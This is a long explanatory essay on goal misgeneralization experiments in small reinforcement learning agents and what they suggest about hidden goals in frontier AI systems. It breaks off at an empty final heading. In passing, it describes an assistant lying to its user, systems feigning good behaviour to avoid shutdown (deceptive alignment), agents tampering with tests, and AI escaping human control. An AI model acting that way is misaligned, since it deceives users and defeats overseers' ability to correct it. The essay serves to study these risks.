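# What small experiments on goal misgeneralization can show about frontier AI systems

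## What is goal misgeneralization, and why is it linked to hidden goals in AI?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that played simple video games. In the best known, CoinRun, an agent that had always earned its reward by reaching a coin at the end of a level kept running to the end after the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere. This interested AI risk researchers because the agent's behaviour in training had looked faultless. A far more capable system might have a wrong goal too, and its developers might not find out until a new situation revealed it.

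### Rewards, proxies and new situations

The experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings and acts, and a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This procedure does not write the reward into the network as a goal. It favours any policy that scores well in training, regardless of what that policy would do in other situations.

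Developers train an agent on one range of situations and then use it in others. This change in situations is called a distribution shift. It is unavoidable in many applications, because nobody can collect training data that match everything the system will later encounter.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the consequence with an invented case. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers train an AI assistant to arrange Alice's social life. Alice likes to meet her friends in restaurants, so the assistant books restaurants. The intended goal, which the reward correctly specified, was to schedule meetings where Alice prefers to have them. But a proxy goal, scheduling meetings in restaurants, would have earned the same reward as long as Alice's habits stayed the same. Then the pandemic arrives and Alice asks for a video call. An assistant with the proxy goal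 is still good at booking tables and at conversation, and it tries to talk her into going out. In the paper's example dialogue, it falsely tells her that she cannot get COVID if she is vaccinated.

Alice's assistant went wrong because of underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several goals equally well and so did not determine which one the system learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to a set of equations with too many unknowns. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, so anyone who needs x to be 3 must supply more information. Similarly, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

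Let R be the reward the designers chose and R′ some other quantity. Suppose that throughout training, behaviour that is good at getting R′ also scores well on R. Then we cannot tell from high training scores whether the agent's behaviour is directed at R or at R′. In a new situation where getting R′ means scoring badly on R, an agent that learned R′ will fail because it competently pursues R′.

When several goals fit the training data, which one a network learns depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts with. The rest is inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect this tendency to favour proxies in many cases, because a proxy can rest on simpler features than the intended goal ("go right" is simpler than "find the coin, wherever it is") and can be satisfied more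 often along the way, which gives the training process more to work with. They expect goal misgeneralization only if training is varied enough to produce skills that still work in new situations, and some proxy is correlated with the reward in training but not later. Meeting both conditions does not make the failure certain, but they are easy to meet, since nearly every real problem calls for varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies.

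Public discussion of goal misgeneralization began before the experiments on it, and Langosco and colleagues trace it to at least 2016, along with an analogy to evolution that still shapes the debate. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet the humans it produced tend to care more about food and love than about the number of their children. Much of this literature uses the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment. An outer failure is a gap between what the designers wanted and the objective they actually trained on. Goal misgeneralization is an inner failure, meaning a gap between that training objective and the one that best describes how the system then behaves.

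### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Reward misspecification means that the reward function rewards the wrong behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human judges, who rewarded it. Recent agents do similar things with software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests. In all these cases the flaw is in the reward, so a developer who repaired it would be working on the right problem.

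In a capability failure, the system is incompetent in the new situation. For example, Alice's assistant might book two dinners for the same evening because it can't use an unfamiliar calendar program properly. We could learn nothing about the assistant's goal from this mistake.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, and it requires that the system keep its skills in new situations. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from misspecification by the agent's score. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. A low score can also result from incompetence, and Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra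 training, would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour, and whether the system represents a goal internally or "wants" anything is a separate question.

The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization matters for safety because greater competence fixes capability failures but can make a misgeneralized goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts how the world will respond to its actions and one that predicts how much reward the result will bring. Improving the first component makes the agent less clumsy, but if the second has a systematic error, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues likewise argue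 that an incapable agent causes accidents, while a capable one with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

### The worry about latent goals

A latent goal is one that would guide a system's behaviour in a situation it has not yet encountered. The restaurant goal was latent in Alice's assistant until there was a pandemic. The worry is that an advanced AI system may behave well only because its goal and the one its designers intended have so far led to the same actions, and that it has never been in the situations that matter most.

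Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed while a system trains. For example, there is no major world war, and clean water is cheap in developed countries. A learned goal may depend on any of these features, and training would not reveal it. Testing has fixed features too. The most important one here is that the system lacks a decisive option, meaning a real opportunity to do irreversible harm or to escape correction. Testers can describe or simulate such an opportunity, but no system has had a real one during testing.

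The simplest version of the worry involves no deceit, since Alice's assistant was not hiding anything while she wanted restaurants. Shah and colleagues describe a version that does, with two hypothetical and very capable systems. One does the task as its designers intend. The other has an undesired goal but behaves well because it knows people may shut it down if it doesn't. The two behave identically throughout training, so even a flawless reward cannot favour one over the other. Ngo and colleagues add that such a system might keep its goal through further training, because good behaviour earns high reward and training reinforces whatever produced that reward, including the goal. They call this deceptive alignment.

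The definition of goal misgeneralization in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes systems that behave as intended in both training and safety testing and diverge only when people put them to use. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this difficulty as central to the subject. Developers cannot safely and directly test whether they have given an advanced AI the right motivations, because the direct test would be to release it where a failure could be catastrophic.

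Critics object that nobody can test such a worry. If it concerns only future systems in situations that nobody can set up today, then no observation can count against it, including good behaviour by present systems. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls arguments of this type "functionally unfalsifiable".

### From small agents to frontier systems

The experiments on goal misgeneralization seem to answer that charge, because anyone with modest resources can build the systems they study, train them and put them in a new situation. But they answer it only if results from these small agents support conclusions about frontier systems, the most capable models that AI companies produce.

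1. Small agents learn proxy goals, even when the reward is correct.
2. The cause is underspecification, which is a general feature of machine learning.
3. The training of frontier systems is underspecified too.
4. So frontier systems may hold proxy goals that no situation has yet exposed.
5. Given decisive options, systems with such goals could do irreversible harm.

Step 1 is an experimental result. It shows that the failure can happen, but little about how often, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, as they acknowledge.

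Step 2 is partly empirical. D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction, changing only details that should not matter, such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed from one another on tests designed to probe them in other ways. If the training data had simply favored the wrong solution, we would expect every copy to show the same defect. So underspecification is common well beyond games. This does not establish that underspecification generally produces wrong goals, since a model that labels medical images does not pursue a goal in the sense that a game-playing agent does.

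*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that is more closely related to goals. Its example is a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, because both policies are optimal on the training data. The two policies differ only where the engineer is mistaken.

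Underspecification makes it possible for an agent to learn a wrong goal, but which goal it learns depends on its inductive bias, as does the amount of contrary evidence needed to change that goal. The game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues went wrong in the same way across different random seeds, which suggests that inductive bias consistently favored one goal over others that fit the training data equally well. In one of their maze experiments, the agent kept using a location as its proxy even when the training data included cases where the proxy failed. Nothing in step 2 guarantees that a very different system will have the same bias.

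Step 3 mixes observation with conjecture. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes the usual route for a frontier system: it first learns to predict large amounts of data, then learns from examples of good responses, and then goes through reinforcement learning, partly on human judgements and partly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers then deploy the system in situations outside that training. The training almost certainly doesn't settle every question about how the system should behave. The more important question is whether it leaves open the choice between acceptable and dangerous goals, and Ngo and colleagues argue that it may. They accept that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but they expect some to remain. Acquiring resources, for example, helps with many real tasks,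 so training might consistently reinforce it as a goal. This is a reasoned expectation, and they urge caution about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalized.

Step 4 is extrapolation. If several goals fit the training, a system may have learned a wrong one, but that doesn't mean it probably has. Shah and colleagues say that their account does not predict which goal training will produce, and they expect inductive biases to make one outcome much more likely than the other in practice. Someone who thinks those biases favour the intended goal can accept steps 1 to 3 and still regard a dangerous latent goal as unlikely.

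Step 5 is extrapolation too, and it adds requirements unrelated to misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review for policymakers, lists three factors that would let AI systems escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity. The experiments on small agents bear only on propensity. Experts disagree about the rest. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch them first.

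## What did the game and gridworld experiments do and find?

Most of the evidence for goal misgeneralization in small agents comes from two 2022 papers with the same basic design. The researchers trained an agent in a situation where the intended goal and some proxy called for the same behaviour, then changed the situation so that the two called for different behaviour and watched what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues ran four such experiments on simple video games. Shah and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, added two gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), a three-dimensional navigation task and two examples from language models, Gopher and InstructGPT.

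### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level, so the supply is nearly endless and an agent can't do well by memorizing a route. Agents trained on only a few levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. This makes Procgen a good place to look for goal misgeneralization, which requires skills that carry over to new situations.

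In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms. A coin lies at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode.

The agent was a neural network designed for images. It took in the current screen as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chose one of 15 actions. Langosco and colleagues left out the standard design's memory component, so each choice depended only on the screen at that moment. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

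After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level and ran the agent without further training. It still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The inferred proxy was "move right", which had been a perfect substitute for "get the coin" in training because the coin was always as far right as the agent could go.

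An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so counting collected coins would overstate how much it seeks the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and a network that did have memory. They averaged results over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. In their videos, it dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end of the level without the coin, and gets no reward when time runs out. They also drew the training levels from a pool of about 100 million, roughly a thousand times as many as Langosco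 and colleagues used. This didn't help, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

"Move right" is a hypothesis about the agent, and other descriptions fit the same behaviour. For example, the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, although a further test with a wall it could pass through favoured "move right". Langosco and colleagues considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy existed, and did not claim to have found the only possible description.

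### Mazes, keys and chests

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese that can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put it in random places at test, the agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese, so it had apparently learned to pursue the location. The researchers had to create this ambiguity in Maze, but CoinRun already had it, because Procgen's own version puts the coin at the far right of every level. This standard benchmark had been rewarding both getting the coin and reaching the far right, which became clear only when the coin was moved.

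Both of these proxies were locations. To test a case where location could not help, Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions. In testing, each maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent could match the training target in shape or colour but not both. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

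It is debatable whether this was a failure. If the designers wanted lines, the agent had the wrong goal, but if they wanted yellow things, it did what it should have. The training reward could not distinguish between these goals because every target was both yellow and a line. I think this experiment is a very clean example of underspecification, but a weaker example of an agent going wrong.

The 89% describes how consistently a trained agent behaved, but it does not show what another training run would produce. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up to the yellow gem experiment, reports that agents' preferences could change when only the seed differed between training runs. A few seeds also produced agents that behaved very differently from the rest in new situations.

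The fourth experiment, Keys and Chests, takes place in a maze. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, and each chest it opens uses up one key. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the episode instead of opening the remaining chests.

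Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike "move right", this proxy never fully matched the intended goal, since an agent that only collected keys would earn nothing. The agent needed keys to earn the reward, but it kept pursuing them after they stopped being useful. Training may have favoured the proxy because keys come up more often than rewards do.

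The delay from collecting extra keys first only slightly reduces the value of the chests. These agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward counts for slightly less the later it arrives. A chest opened 100 steps late is still worth about 90% of its value. An agent that wastes the rest of its episode on the inventory display is therefore a much clearer failure than one that takes a detour and then opens every chest.

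### Worlds that the agent changes by acting in them

Langosco and colleagues changed the environment themselves, while Shah and colleagues asked whether an agent could cause such a change through its own actions.

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. Picking up a shield gives no reward, but when a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

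Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and then ran them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so always preferring shields earns about the same reward as preferring them only while there are monsters. In a longer episode, the agent often destroys all the monsters, after which shields have no use. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields anyway, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

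The 25-step agents did not pursue only shields, and Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal somewhere between the intended one and the most extreme version of the proxy. The agents had the relevant information, since in training they were sometimes rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But an agent could do well in short episodes without making full use of this information. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

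For each episode length, the researchers trained ten agents for at least three billion steps each, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each. So the difference between the groups isn't due to one odd run.

Tree Gridworld removes the separation between training and testing. The agent earns +1 for every tree it chops on a 10-by-10 board, which starts with ten trees, and it learns continuously while the world runs on without ever being reset. New trees appear at a rate that depends on how many are left. If n trees are standing and n is less than 10, the chance of a new tree on each step is

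r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, the chance is about 29% per step. With one tree it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. Over the long run the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow back, so it should leave plenty standing.

Early in training the agent was bad at chopping and the board was usually full of trees. Getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it was good enough to clear the board, the trees disappeared in most of the 256 copies of the world that ran in parallel, and the agent got almost no reward for a long time. By the end of training it had learned to leave the trees mostly alone when there were six or fewer, and the board usually held between six and nine. But when Shah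 and colleagues set r_min to zero, so that a cleared board stayed empty, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

The tree-chopping agent could fairly be called just ignorant. It had seldom experienced scarcity and needed a long time to learn how to deal with it, which is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' requirement that a little tuning should be enough to get the intended behaviour. They would reply that its chopping skills were intact and that it used them for something other than the intended goal. I think this is the weakest of their reinforcement learning examples as evidence about goals. It is better evidence that letting a system keep learning after deployment helps only if its mistakes leave it something to learn from.

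### An agent that follows a bad guide

The Cultural Transmission experiment used an agent that the Cultural General Intelligence Team had built for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a project on how AI agents can learn by watching others. The agent moves around a hilly three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It earns +1 for entering the spheres in the right cyclic order and −1 for entering a wrong one. The order changes from one episode to the next, and the agent isn't told what it is. With five spheres, a random guess at the start has a one in twelve chance of being right.

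In training, the agent often had a partner, an expert bot that knew the right order. The bot disappeared for parts of the episode, so the agent had to remember the route as well as follow it. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but it was also trained to predict the bot's position, which encouraged it to pay attention to the bot. After training, the agent could follow a human's route in worlds it had never seen and continue after the human had left.

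Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It seems to have learned the proxy goal "follow the partner", because doing so in training had always led to the right spheres.

The Cultural Transmission agent had more opportunity to correct itself than any of the others. The CoinRun agent saw only the screen and had no memory, so it had no way to detect that it had lost the reward by running past the coin. The Cultural Transmission agent had a memory and received its own past reward as an input. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) write in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the agent could observe that it was getting negative reward and still followed the wrong bot. They would have preferred it to notice the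 first penalty, stop following the bot and work out the order for itself.

The Cultural General Intelligence Team report that the agent could not solve the task when they left the bot out. The agent may therefore have lacked a skill that the intended response to an anti-expert required, which was finding the order by experiment. Shah and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The team did see the skill emerge in an agent trained in a small flat world with no obstacles, but not in the version that Shah and colleagues used. Perhaps a little extra training would have produced it there, which would satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition, but they don't report trying this.

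Poor exploration explains why the agent didn't find the right order, but I don't think it explains why the agent kept following a partner that led it to penalty after penalty. The agent could certainly have stopped, and standing still would have earned it about zero.

### Why these count as goal failures

To count an outcome as goal misgeneralization, the researchers had to rule out that the agent had simply broken down in an unfamiliar setting. One way was to show what a breakdown looks like. When Shah and colleagues turned the Cultural Transmission agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Langosco and colleagues give a similar example in their conference slides, where changing the image contrast corrupts what the CoinRun agent sees. Both agents failed, but neither appeared to be pursuing a goal.

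Langosco and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately in CoinRun. An agent that died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level had a capability failure. An agent that missed the coin but still reached the end had misgeneralized its goal. Reaching the end takes a lot of skill, so such an agent had shown that it could handle the game. In many levels it could have succeeded by doing less, because the coin was before the end.

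Shah and colleagues also required the agent to perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new setting, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it. This demanding requirement excluded some of their own candidates. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, their follow-up post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a language model that was supposed to summarize articles but sometimes made up facts. They dropped it because its behaviour seemed weird rather than like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

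The case for calling these goal failures is strongest for CoinRun, the corner maze and Cultural Transmission, where one short description covers nearly everything the agent did. It is weaker for Tree Gridworld and for Monster Gridworld, where the agent's behaviour was mixed.

### Which failures the researchers built

Only one of the seven experiments, Cultural Transmission, involved a failure that nobody had set out to produce. The agent's creators had seen in their own tests that it kept following a bot that started well and then went wrong. Shah et al. heard about this from a colleague and made the test harsher by using a partner that was wrong from the start.

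The others were demonstrations, and some took considerable work. A team member, writing from memory in the follow-up post, says the team knew from the beginning which mechanism they wanted Monster Gridworld to show but had to adjust the setup quite a bit to get clean results. At one point the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. Tree Gridworld was meant to be a version of the same game for an agent that never stops learning. The team couldn't get any training method to work on it and eventually replaced the shields with trees.

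Langosco and colleagues also chose their settings to produce failures. The idea for Keys and Chests came from a 2019 proposal on the same forum, and the idea for the corner maze came from a 2020 one. So people expected agents to learn proxies in these settings before anyone ran the experiments. CoinRun is an intermediate case, since the training game was close to the standard one and only the test was new.

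The researchers looked for settings that fail cleanly and published those, so seven successes out of seven don't show that such failures are common.

The results are still informative because the researchers arranged the ambiguity but did not program the agent to resolve it in favour of the proxy. In the corner maze, an agent that went to the cheese would have scored just as well in training. The tuning of Monster Gridworld also shows that the expected proxy did not appear automatically. When running away from monsters worked, the agent learned to do that instead.

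### How little these agents could do

All seven experiments used systems that were very limited even by the standards of their time. Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen so that doing well depends mainly on recognizing the important objects on the screen and making the right movements. Its games have 15 actions, equivalent to the buttons of a simple game controller. The gridworld agents moved around a small board that they could see in full, and their networks had two small image-processing layers. The Cultural Transmission agent was the most capable. It had five continuous controls for moving, turning, looking up and down, and jumping or crouching, and it perceived the world through a 14-by-14 grid of distance readings.

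None of these agents could use language, and their observations contained no information about their trainers, training, testing or the possibility that someone might change or shut them down. Such an agent can have a latent goal, in the sense that its preference for the right-hand side of the screen makes no visible difference until someone moves the coin. But it can't hide that goal, because hiding it would require some idea of who is watching and what they would do.

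Because the experiments are simple, researchers know exactly what the reward was, can change one feature of the world at a time, and can train another agent in a day or two to check a result. The simplicity also means the experiments are relevant only to worries about latent goals that don't involve deceit.

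## Were these agents really pursuing goals?

Researchers chose descriptions such as "move right" and "follow the partner" after watching an agent behave. The argument about frontier systems is that a system may have a goal that no situation has exposed yet, so it works only if such descriptions can predict behaviour in new situations. If the CoinRun agent has a goal, we can ask what it would do to reach that goal in an unfamiliar place. But if it only has a habit of pressing right, we learn much less from the experiments about a system that plans. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both define goals by behaviour, but their definitions can give different answers even about whether a thermostat has a goal.

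### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues built on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which formalized an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett observed that people explain some systems mechanically and others as if they had beliefs and desires. The mechanical explanation is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. The network's mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

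Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when the observer describes it as a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by what it optimizes. The observer records a trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of what the system saw and did, and works out how probable it is under each type of description. In the version that Langosco and colleagues use, this takes two sums:

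p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. Each η is a prior, the weight the observer gives a candidate before seeing any behaviour. The weights must add up to one, so when there are many candidates, most get very little weight. For almost any short path, some device can reproduce it, but that device is one of very many (about 10^14 in the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues), so the device sum is high only when a simple rule fits.

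On this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. The observer can also rank the candidate goals, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each candidate goal was to reach a particular square, and the agent model allowed for some mistakes. Devices could react only to the type of cell directly ahead. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the two sums, so a lower number means a better explanation.

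| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, the probability of an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^−(D − A)), where A and D are the row's agent and device numbers. For the misgeneralizing path, D − A is 15.9, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^15.9 to one, or about eight million to one. For the incompetent path, D − A is −3, which gives a probability of 0.047, not the 0.0674 in the table. Rounding can explain the difference, since an unrounded D − A of about −2.6 would give 0.0674.

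The incompetent path was hard to explain either way, and the device description fit it only slightly better. Langosco and colleagues scripted all of these paths rather than taking them from trained networks, and the misgeneralizing one is the shortest route to the old location. So the table shows that the calculation sorts clear cases correctly, which is a useful check on the definition but not evidence about CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

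Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the definition formalizes goal-directedness but does not say what counts as low reward. The answer depends on the comparison. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, which is far worse than the best policy but the same as standing still. The Cultural Transmission agent did worse than an agent moving at random. Marklund and colleagues propose that performance is harmful only if it falls below what would have happened with no agent at all. By that standard, the CoinRun agent, the most famous example of goal misgeneralization, does no harm.

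### Goals as tasks the system already does well

Shah and colleagues drop the comparison with devices. They count a task among a system's capabilities even if the system needs a little tuning to do it, but they call its behaviour consistent with a goal only if it does the task well without tuning. Goals are therefore the capabilities that a system's behaviour already shows. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, as the CoinRun agent's was in training with getting the coin, reaching the end of the level and moving right. The altered levels ruled out only the first.

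Since this definition concerns only behaviour, it also applies to systems trained without reinforcement learning, such as language models. But it is easy to satisfy. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it keeps a room near the chosen temperature without further tuning, whereas Orseau and colleagues would call it a toss-up whether the thermostat has one. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases from their examples by requiring a non-trivial task.

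A more important consequence is that a goal in this sense is specific to a setting. We can't infer from the tasks an agent does well in the altered levels which tasks it would do well in a third kind of level. A claim about a latent goal is then a prediction about behaviour in a situation nobody has observed, and it needs other evidence to support it.

### Two proxies inside one CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues also tested which proxy the CoinRun agent had learned. The critic's reward estimates are used to train the actor but not to choose actions. The agent's actions can therefore differ from those the critic's estimates would favor, as jbkjr and Langosco (2021) explained in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early write-up of the experiments.

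The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. To test the actor, they replaced the wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so the actor moved away from the place where the estimate was highest.

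The critic's proxy was therefore something like "be at the wall", and the actor's was "move right". Training never distinguished between them, because every successful episode ended at the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

These tests also show how much the description of an agent's goal depends on which tests someone has run. The 2021 write-up described the agent's objective as getting to the end of the level. Jacob Hilton, who had helped develop the interpretability tools used in the project, agreed in a comment that this was clearly a better description than getting the coin. In the later test with the permeable wall, the agent did not stop at the end.

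Looking inside the network did not settle the question. Earlier work with Hilton's tools had suggested that a CoinRun network attached value to the coin, but that network also ran past the coin when jbkjr and Langosco moved it. On the altered levels, the tools generally showed no positive value for the coin, and a search for parts of the network that detect coins was inconclusive. Hilton pointed out that the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the training levels, so they were less familiar to the network than the researchers had realized.

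### Several goals in one maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the inside of one of these agents. It examines a maze network of about 3.5 million parameters from Langosco's team. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region, a slightly looser placement than in the corner maze.

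With the cheese elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the two places split at some point, which they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so for this network the intended behaviour was the more common one. A statistical model that knew only three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time:

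- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

The third distance is odd because the agent can't walk through walls, so an efficient planner would use the number of steps to the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that visual closeness to the cheese activates cheese-seeking, which sounds more like a reaction than a calculation. The evidence for this is modest. Leaving out the third distance reduced accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the effect was missing or reversed in 4 of the 13 networks they compared.

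The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

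This control was only partial. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than any edit, so the 11 channels were not the only part of the network involved. Swapping these channels' values between mazes with the cheese in the same place should have made almost no difference, but it changed the network's action probabilities more than the same swap in 11 randomly chosen channels did. Mini and colleagues say these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

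The network represents where the cheese is, and this representation affects what the network does. That does not show that it represents a goal, because one can also redirect a thermostat by warming its sensor, and a thermostat is not an agent. Another experiment gives another reason for doubt. The researchers measured the activity that the cheese adds to the network and subtracted it, and the network often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The subtraction may have stopped the network from seeing the cheese without changing what it would do if it saw it. Adding the same activity did not make the network seek the cheese more.

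A system with several goals can also look as if it has none. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed towards one coloured balloon and then turned towards another, scoring each explanation so that lower was better. When the observer allowed for a change of goal, the agent explanation scored 30.3 and the device explanation 64.5. When the observer assumed a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for a change of goal.

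### Habits, goals and what carries over

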